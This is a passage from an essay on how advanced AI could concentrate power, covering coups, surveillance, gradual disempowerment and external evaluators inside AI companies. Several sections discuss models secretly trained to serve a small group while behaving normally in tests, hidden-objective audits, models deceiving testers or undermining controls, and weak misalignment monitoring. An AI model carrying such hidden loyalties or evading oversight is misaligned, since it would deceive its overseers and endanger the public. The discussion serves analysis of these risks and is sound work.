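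Printing later became expensive again. Huxley, like Russell, thought mass-circulation newspapers helped concentrate power. A cheap and attractive paper needed money from advertisers, a political party or the government, and he thought it would praise whoever paid. He also blamed readers. When a New York union surveyed its members, 60% named the same newspaper as the most untruthful in the area, yet more than 40% read it every day because it had better comic strips and more sensational stories.

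The internet made publishing cheap again, but most people now find what they read through the services of a few large companies. Governments can also cut it off through its cables and service providers. During the protests of January 2011, the Egyptian government disconnected almost the whole country within hours. It restored the connection five days later, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned the following week. China's rulers filter the internet instead of switching it off, and they have had much more success.

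Huxley did not think science itself favoured large organisations. Inventors had mostly worked for large organisations because they had the money, but he thought inventors could just as well design tools for small workshops and co-operatives. He relied on estimates by the American writer Ralph Borsodi, who believed mass production was worthwhile for only about a third of goods, because for the rest the cost of long-distance distribution cancelled out the savings.

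### A century of growing companies

American tax records suggest that Huxley was too hopeful. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses them to produce the best long-run measure of the merging that Russell predicted. Since 1918 the tax authority has published tables showing how many corporations fall into each size band and how much they own, sell or earn. The tables do not identify individual firms, so the paper estimates the share of the largest 1% and 0.1% of corporations by fitting a curve to the bands. Adding up the top bands gives nearly the same answers.

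| Share of all US corporations' total | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|
| Assets, top 1% | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Assets, top 0.1% | 47% (1931) | 88% (2018) |
| Sales, top 1% | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Net income, top 1% | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |

Most of the increase in concentration came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and later in services and trade. The top 1% of wholesale and retail companies held 49% of their sector's assets in the 1930s, 54% in the 1970s and 86% in the 2010s. Large companies became very good at distribution, which was supposed to be their weakness. An earlier version of the research found that concentration rose most in industries that used more technology and had higher fixed costs, as we would expect from Russell's argument about expensive railways.

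But these figures do not show power moving to a single centre. The United States had 463,000 corporations in 1930 and 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1% grew from about 460 companies to about 5,800. Concentration also rose among a fixed number of firms, at least in manufacturing, where the hundred largest held about 20% of assets in 1909 and more than 50% by the 1970s. But researchers who study only the twenty or so largest companies in the whole economy tend to find a weaker trend.

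A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean more power over customers. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run rise in profit margins, and they did not try to measure market power. When a national chain opens in a town that had only one grocer, national concentration rises, but shoppers in the town get more choice.

Large companies in the democracies did not merge with the state, either. Governments did grow, and American public spending rose from about a tenth of national output in the 1920s to more than a third today. But the British state, which took over coal, electricity and the railways in the 1940s, had sold them all by the end of the 1990s, and is now taking passenger trains back. The American government broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984. It took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but such purchases are still unusual. Russell's 1938 claim that economic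 and political power must become unified has therefore failed so far. His 1952 claim that organisations merge unless people resist is consistent with this history, since democracies did resist, with competition laws, elections and sales of state companies.

### Counting democracies

Democracy has been in decline. The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in more than twenty years. About 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from roughly half ten years earlier. Much of that increase comes from V-Dem's decision to classify India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, as an autocracy from 2017 onward. Some other researchers still call India a democracy.

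These figures cannot show whether technology is to blame. Technology has advanced throughout the past century, while democracy retreated between the world wars, spread after 1945 and again from the mid-1970s, and began to retreat once more around 2010. Smartphones and social media reached most countries at about the same time, so there is no similar group of countries without them to use as a comparison, and their arrival coincided with a financial crisis and the rise of China. Comparing rich countries with poor ones doesn't solve the problem. Most technologically advanced countries are democracies, but they are also richer and better educated, and many have been democratic for a long time.

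The figures would also miss any influence experts have behind the scenes, because V-Dem mainly measures elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive.

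## How could advanced AI let a few people rule without the rest?

Every technology that worried Russell needed many people to run it. Bombers needed pilots and mechanics, newspapers needed printers, and power stations needed stokers. Even if only a few people gave the orders, many others had to carry them out and could refuse, but advanced AI might do their work instead.

### The power to refuse

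On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Thousands of police and soldiers had gathered to stop them, but the local authorities held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that May, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters. The government arrested him and found officers who would obey, and in June the army shot its way into the city. One person's refusal achieves little unless others join in, but rulers can never be sure that others won't.

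*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states depend on ordinary people. They need workers to pay taxes, officials to apply the law, and soldiers and police to enforce it. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies can be only so repressive today because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people will be.

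Needing fewer people also makes a plot easier to hide. If each person who has to know about it independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 90% with ten plotters, 37% with a hundred and about 0.004% with a thousand. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a plot that needs ten people and a lot of AI is clearly less likely to be exposed than one that needs a thousand people.

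AI systems might refuse orders too, but they would not decide individually, as human soldiers do. Ten thousand drones running the same model will probably all obey an unlawful order or all reject it, and whoever trains the model largely decides which.

Russell assumed that a dictator must keep the troops loyal, and thought better rations would be enough. The AI writers share his fear of a ruling group that nobody can dislodge, but they think it could do without loyal troops altogether. They seem to have reached this idea without him. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, does not mention him, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a different Russell, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) refers to Michels and Galbraith.

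The argument also weakens the case that experts will rule. Michels's party officials and Veblen's engineers owed whatever power they had to being hard to replace. If AI can design and run a power station, an engineer who threatens to strike has no more leverage than a shop assistant. The people in charge could be owners, generals or presidents who know very little about engineering or AI. They would still be an oligarchy, but their power would come from controlling AI rather than from their own expertise.

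### A coup with very few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize a government. In the first, military AI is openly loyal to one person. A president might insist that the army's drones obey the president rather than the law, much as some dictators keep a private guard.

In the second, the loyalty is hidden. A few people at an AI company train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests, and the army then buys it. If the company uses that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass to the new model without anyone inserting it again.

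The third danger is exclusive access. If a company's leaders or a few officials have much better AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers. Outsiders might not know such a system existed.

Sixty soldiers seized power in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten did so in Ghana in 1981, according to Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. In an established democracy the rest of the army probably would, which is one reason coups there are rare. AI could help a small group succeed even there by defeating or disabling the forces that would otherwise resist.

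This can't happen until armies rely heavily on AI that acts without human operators. Hadshar cites forecasters who gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, and fielding one such weapon is much less than automating an army. Generals also have reason to be careful about weapons that might obey somebody else. But they could hurry if they were at war or feared losing one.

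An AI model's secret loyalties may be hard to conceal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, failed. But an army that buys a model as a finished product could have as little access as the fourth team, and a company's best engineers might hide a loyalty much better than the researchers hid their goal.

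Because copies of a model act alike, AI could also be safer than human soldiers. If a model reliably refused unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them, and a leader could not replace one copy with a more obedient one. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to answer to legitimate authority, giving judges or a legal panel an off switch, and banning the weapons from domestic use. These rules would help only if the person planning a coup could not have the model retrained.

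Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about undemocratic countries with large data centres. He puts AI companies fourth, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one. These companies have the best systems and great influence over their users, but they lack a state's legitimacy, and much of what they would need to do to take power is illegal.

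As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in this ranking. The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. But Amodei's first remedy against autocracy, to stop selling advanced chips to China, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He may still be right about China, which already combines advanced AI with one-party rule and mass surveillance, but readers should probably not rely on him to decide how low AI companies should rank.

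### Cameras and protests in China

There is some evidence on whether AI helps a government prevent unrest. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, studied the Chinese police's use of facial recognition by combining nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents. Local police tended to buy more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

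To find out whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which police cannot control. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in a storm. Good weather led to less unrest in areas that had bought more of the technology. The companies also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before, some of it for ordinary businesses. Carvalho cites related work by the same team, which found that China was exporting the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies.

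We can use the weather to identify which days suited protesters, but it did not determine which police forces bought cameras. Forces that bought more may also have hired more informers or become better at keeping protests out of the news. The study also covers AI that helps the police rather than replacing them, since in 2019 a camera could identify a protester but an officer still had to make the arrest.

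Later events suggest that the effect had limits and that protests could still influence the government. In November 2022, after years of camera purchases, people in more than a dozen Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. Police used phone data and facial recognition to track down some of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks.

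AI has become much better since then at interpreting what people write and say. Amodei fears that it could go through a whole country's conversations, list everyone who disagrees with the government, and detect opposition before anyone organises a march. *AI-tocracy* cannot show whether that would work, because cameras only record people who have already gone outside.

### Ruling through advice

A group with the best AI might be able to take power without a coup. In an invented scenario from Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a secret council of nine. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

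By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes, and unemployment is rising. Apex wants to merge with its rival Paradox AI, which would give the new company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but the council's economic models predict a collapse and a Chinese victory, so the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, mostly built by Apex or Paradox, hear that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force but don't need to.

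The president resembles Russell's minister who cannot cope with his civil servants, except that a company takes the place of the civil service. The president has every formal power but no way to judge the forecast. Consulting two advisers doesn't help the public either, because Apex and Paradox want the same merger. In Krishna and Morgan's model of rival experts, a second opinion is worth most when it comes from someone who wants a different result.

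The scenario depends on nobody getting good advice from outside the two companies. The president could ask economists, a foreign government's AI or a company that would lose from the merger. Six of the nine council members do not work for Apex and have good reason to be suspicious. Hadshar argues that almost everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in preventing such a concentration of power. But they would have to notice the danger in time, which is hard if progress is very fast and much of it is secret.

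The executives would also have to trust their own AI, even if they could not check its work either. Hadshar notes that people who fear an AI might turn on them may be less willing to use it to seize power. If they use it anyway and it has aims of its own, they could end up holding office without being in control, as the Merovingian kings did.

### An elite that needs nobody

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, is more concerned with wealth than with secret plots. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. In it, the American government first exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data so that they can stay ahead of China. It then pays for some of their work, protects their secrets and limits competition among them. Because the companies can borrow cheaply, they buy up power stations, chip factories and the businesses that use AI, until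 much of the economy belongs to a few companies closely tied to the security services.

Firms that replace their workers with AI become easy for AI companies to exploit. Suppose an accounting firm dismisses its fifty accountants and hands their work to an AI, and the supplier then doubles its price. The firm pays because the accountants have by now found other jobs or forgotten the tax code. The AI companies could also threaten to cut off a business, or a whole country, that displeased them. As income tax receipts disappeared, the government would depend on the AI companies for revenue and have to consult them about how to spend it.

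Russell also expected large companies and the state to merge. Carvalho gives a more specific reason for this than Russell does. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war has reason to both protect and control the companies that build it. But AI companies can exploit their customers only if there are few suppliers. If five companies sell equally good AI, an accounting firm can switch when one raises its price.

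Carvalho's second argument, which does not depend on monopolies, is that AI and robots could mean the rich no longer need workers or fear unrest. Medieval lords were brutal, but they needed a blacksmith, a clerk and peasants to grow their food. Later, factory owners needed healthy workers who could read, which gave them a reason to support public schools and hospitals. They also feared strikes and revolution. Without that need and fear, the rich would have much less reason to pay for anyone else's education or health.

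Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. The factory switches from making cars for sale to making robots that cook, clean, build houses and farm the family's land. The family no longer needs customers or staff, and because it sells nothing, the government struggles to tax it. He thinks total economic output could even shrink.

This family still has to trade with other owners to get medicines, as well as chips and metals for its robots. It also needs someone to stop the government or a neighbour with more robots from taking its land. If thousands of such families survived, each with its own machines, ordinary people would have lost power, but no single group would hold all of it. Carvalho's argument therefore explains how most people might lose power better than it explains why one group would end up with all of it.

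He also expects people to become worse at the work that AI takes over. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants in programming contests. A teenager who reads this may decide not to learn programming. If many do the same, AlphaCode 2 might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. This affects control as well as wages, because people who have lost a skill find it harder to take the work back.

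### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary people could lose nearly all their influence even if nobody wanted them to. Companies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that waited for human approval. Governments would automate their offices and armies to keep up with one another. Each decision could be sensible on its own but would make people slightly less necessary.

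If people lose influence in one part of society, such as the economy, they cannot easily use another part, such as the state, to make up for it. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this turns the economic problem into a political one, because citizens lose their leverage over the state just as they come to rely on it for their income.

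They expect a similar change in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, because only people could spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms.

This is closer to Ellul than to Russell, because competition drives the change and nobody has to be in charge. The result may not be an oligarchy. Politicians could go on winning elections and signing laws while AI drafts, interprets and carries out those laws. The few at the top would then have lost control along with everyone else. Unlike Ellul, Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways of measuring the change, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and AI's share of national income. If AI did most of the work for decades and voters still got their way, that would count heavily against the theory.

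The main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and ignore most other people. The evidence is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) concluded that oil makes countries less democratic, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income, at least while citizens still staff the police and civil service.

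Pensioners are another problem for the theory. Most of them no longer work, and they would be unlikely to win a violent uprising, yet politicians in rich countries are often afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those votes count only because officials and soldiers would refuse to help politicians ignore an election. If so, the vote can give people a great deal of power without economic leverage, but perhaps not without officials and soldiers who will defend it.

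*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which is doubtful because mass unemployment could cause riots, a financial crisis or the election of a government that taxes data centres out of existence. Any of these might slow AI down before people became unnecessary. But a pause would save people only if they used it to change something, since the same competition would resume afterwards.

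### How long would it take?

All of these accounts require AI to replace a great many people, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect that to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a technology's effects depend on how quickly organisations change, not just on what the technology can do. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the building and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also think many people will move into jobs supervising and controlling AI, which would preserve some of the power to refuse.

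Amodei agrees that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says the delay will "merely buy us time". He thinks new companies built around AI will replace the slow ones, and predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Electricity was adopted far more slowly, but AI companies are about the quickest adopters there are. Hospitals and tax offices have older computers, stricter rules and fewer staff who like trying new software.

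Slow adoption of AI would make Hadshar's scenario, in which AI companies pay most federal taxes three years after the breakthrough, much less plausible. It does less to rule out a coup, because a president who wants an automated guard does not have to wait for hospitals and accountants to adopt AI. It hardly reduces the risk of gradual disempowerment, which could still happen over fifty years. Voters would have more elections in which to stop a slow change, but also more time to get used to it.

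### Rivals and cheap copies

A group cannot have exclusive access to the best AI if its rivals have something nearly as good. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the frontier. Anyone with enough computing power can also run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the best of these some months behind the leaders. In early December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had published a month earlier.

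Carvalho recognized that this objection was strong in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model that had apparently been cheap to train. If advanced AI is cheap everywhere, he writes, the leading companies could not threaten to cut anyone off, and every country could have its own AI. But he thinks profits might then go to whoever builds the most popular services on the models, as they went to Google and Amazon rather than to the firms that supplied the internet's equipment. Governments might also ban the publication of powerful models for security reasons.

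People with access to the same model can also have unequal power. A dissident with one good computer may be able to run a few copies of an open-weight model, while the government runs a million. She could use hers to find out that an official forecast is nonsense, which would be valuable in Hadshar's scenario, but they would be little help against a swarm of drones.

A lag of a few months could also come to matter more. If AI doubles in ability every six months, a leader six months ahead of a rival has AI that is twice as capable. If AI takes over the research and both sides start doubling every two months, the same six-month lag makes the leader's AI eight times as capable. If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows too. Amodei fears such a runaway lead, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were already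 improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

The leading AI developer's advantage might not keep growing for long. Rivals can hire its staff, copy its published ideas and train their models on its models' answers. Research also needs chips and power plants, which take time to build however clever the researchers are. And if the easiest improvements come first, the leader will slow down before its followers do.

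One country would also need a long time to become rich enough to ignore all the others. Amodei thinks AI might allow economic growth of 10–20% a year. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 15% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce half of the world's output after ten years, but 99% only after about fifty-two. It would have to keep its technology from spreading for all that time, and Hadshar adds that this would probably require giving up much of its foreign trade.

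Competition between countries is therefore a fairly good protection against a single world oligarchy, but it protects the people inside each country much less. Amodei points out that several powers with equally good AI could each repress their own populations, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A citizen gains little from a foreign rival's AI unless she can use it herself. Open-weight models might allow her to, but her government could still stop her from owning a computer powerful enough to run one, much as Russell worried that governments could keep people from getting paper.

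## Can the public check AI companies and their systems?

A citizen can run an open-weight model at home and test it, but she learns nothing about the stronger models that AI companies keep for their own use. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) Mowshowitz thinks the data on unreleased models rule this out, but voters can only learn about those models from the companies or from people the companies let in.

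### What METR saw at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up.

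The public can examine some of the evidence. Anthropic combines its models' test scores into an index, and METR estimated that this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic who trusted only the published numbers could therefore still believe the speed-up was small.

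METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included details of bottlenecks, which matter because a doubling is much less alarming if a chip shortage is about to slow research down. METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Outsiders may have needed an answer to this question more than any other, because the division is a choice about priorities, and people can have a view on it without understanding the research.

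METR's access revealed uncertainty that readers of Anthropic's own publications could not have known about. In August, the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private one.

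METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations for future models rather than anything it had observed, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

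### When the experts cannot check either

The people who build AI models don't fully understand them, whereas Russell assumed that experts understood their own subject. One of their main worries is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic claimed in its August report that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

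The public relies on engineers, who rely on tests that may miss what they are meant to detect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. Accountants can audit a company because they agree on how to measure profit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on a safety test because its training taught it to pass such tests. She concludes that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on experts' opaque judgement.

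Anthropic had the right to veto the misalignment review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The evaluators had read only an internal report, so they had fairly little confidential information to reveal. The November team saw far more and could publish only a small part of its best evidence. Deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but harder for others to check.

### Who may publish, cut or delay

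Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions.

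Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced places for METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research group Transluce, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Another, Apollo Research, is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It describes its arrangement in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

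| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| What OpenAI may ask to cut | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may not publish | Anything learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Any result about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
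| What the evaluator may say about these limits | How they affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether cuts affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask an evaluator to delay publication. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will see them, although the public did not elect those people.

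The rule about internal models could hide a lot from the public. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, Transluce could tell the board committee but not the public, even if hundreds of OpenAI's engineers were using that model every day.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations evaluating OpenAI seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people. By December, Apollo was warning that the narrowed scope might prevent it from reaching a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access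 During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

The right to describe the limits may be the most useful part of these agreements for ordinary readers. They cannot judge Apollo's experiments, but they can count how often OpenAI refused to confirm what its staff had said. This is Lippmann's test of who resists an investigation, and it requires no knowledge of AI. But a company with real trade secrets will sometimes refuse, just as a company with something to hide will.

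### Three researchers lose their jobs

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

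The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can reveal something confidential while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. An outsider can't judge how serious the breach was without knowing what the researchers passed on, which OpenAI says is sensitive. An independent investigator with access to the messages could settle much of this without publishing them.

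The dismissals probably matter to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. NPR reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. An engineer who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to tell Apollo what she knows.

### How independent are the evaluators?

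Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR, and the people involved know each other too well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of them. The rules for accountants would probably disqualify several of its evaluators.

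METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, apart from free use of its models. But one member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. METR deserves credit for being honest about these facts, but they also support Gyges's argument.

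The same problem can arise in government. In a letter (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked ministers how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Very few people understand advanced AI, so companies, evaluators and governments keep hiring from the same small group, which makes them weaker rivals.

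Still, Gyges's argument goes too far. METR published a conclusion that the company had played down, said publicly that the company's monitoring looked weak, and told readers how much was missing. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to do that. METR's weakness is that it cannot make the company act on its findings.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Both groups keep most of what they learn secret. The important difference is that bank supervisors have a legal right to enter the bank and can order it to change. Even these powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had found many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them in time.

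### Can a parliament see the evidence?

Elected politicians could give an evaluator's work some of the force it lacks, if they could see it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused in a letter on 4 December. White accepts that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off.

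Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a reasonable answer to the company's argument. A committee that keeps the report secret does not help Anthropic's competitors, although every extra copy makes a leak more likely. The members probably could not follow much of the missing material themselves, but they could hire someone who did not depend on Anthropic's goodwill to read it.

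British parliamentary committees have a formal power to demand documents, but it is hard to use against a company based abroad. In 2018, one committee wanted internal Facebook papers that an American software entrepreneur held because of a lawsuit. It got them by sending a parliamentary officer to find him during a business trip to London. The United States Congress has much stronger powers over companies in California, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal for it to subpoena Anthropic.

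Governments also rely on companies to volunteer their models for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute. White's letter said that the company greatly valued its work with the institute.

### What the law now requires

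European law gives officials some of the powers Byrne lacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the European Union, test the models itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The makers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the office.

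California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which is useful because a company may not release its strongest model for months. But these summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Companies may also redact the documents they publish, though they must give a reason and keep the full version for five years. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

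Both the European and Californian laws protect some whistleblowers. California's protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, if they report their concerns to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, so a researcher who took those concerns to METR would probably have less protection. Since August, European rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can sometimes go to the press without losing protection, for example if the authorities do not act, but it is doubtful that this helps a researcher in San Francisco much.

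These laws mostly move information from company experts to government experts. Voters still cannot judge a risk assessment held by officials in Sacramento or Brussels. But they can replace the politicians who appoint those officials, and legislatures can change the officials' powers. Neither has comparable control over METR, so the law makes public control possible in a way that private agreements do not. Whether it works will depend on the officials having enough staff who understand the subject, and Anthropic and OpenAI can pay those people much more.

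### Could everyone have an expert?

AI might also help the public directly by explaining technical questions to voters, which would weaken Russell's premise that they cannot follow them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A voter in Taiwan could ask a model to explain a report on earthquake risks at a nuclear plant, and ask again at any hour if she does not understand the answer. Lippmann thought citizens had no time to study public affairs, and AI tutoring that costs little or nothing is one of the best remedies anyone has offered.

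Some experimental evidence supports this. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Those who used a chatbot to research political questions came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, and they gained about as much as those who searched the internet. This is encouraging, but it suggests chatbots were an alternative to search engines rather than a great advance on them.

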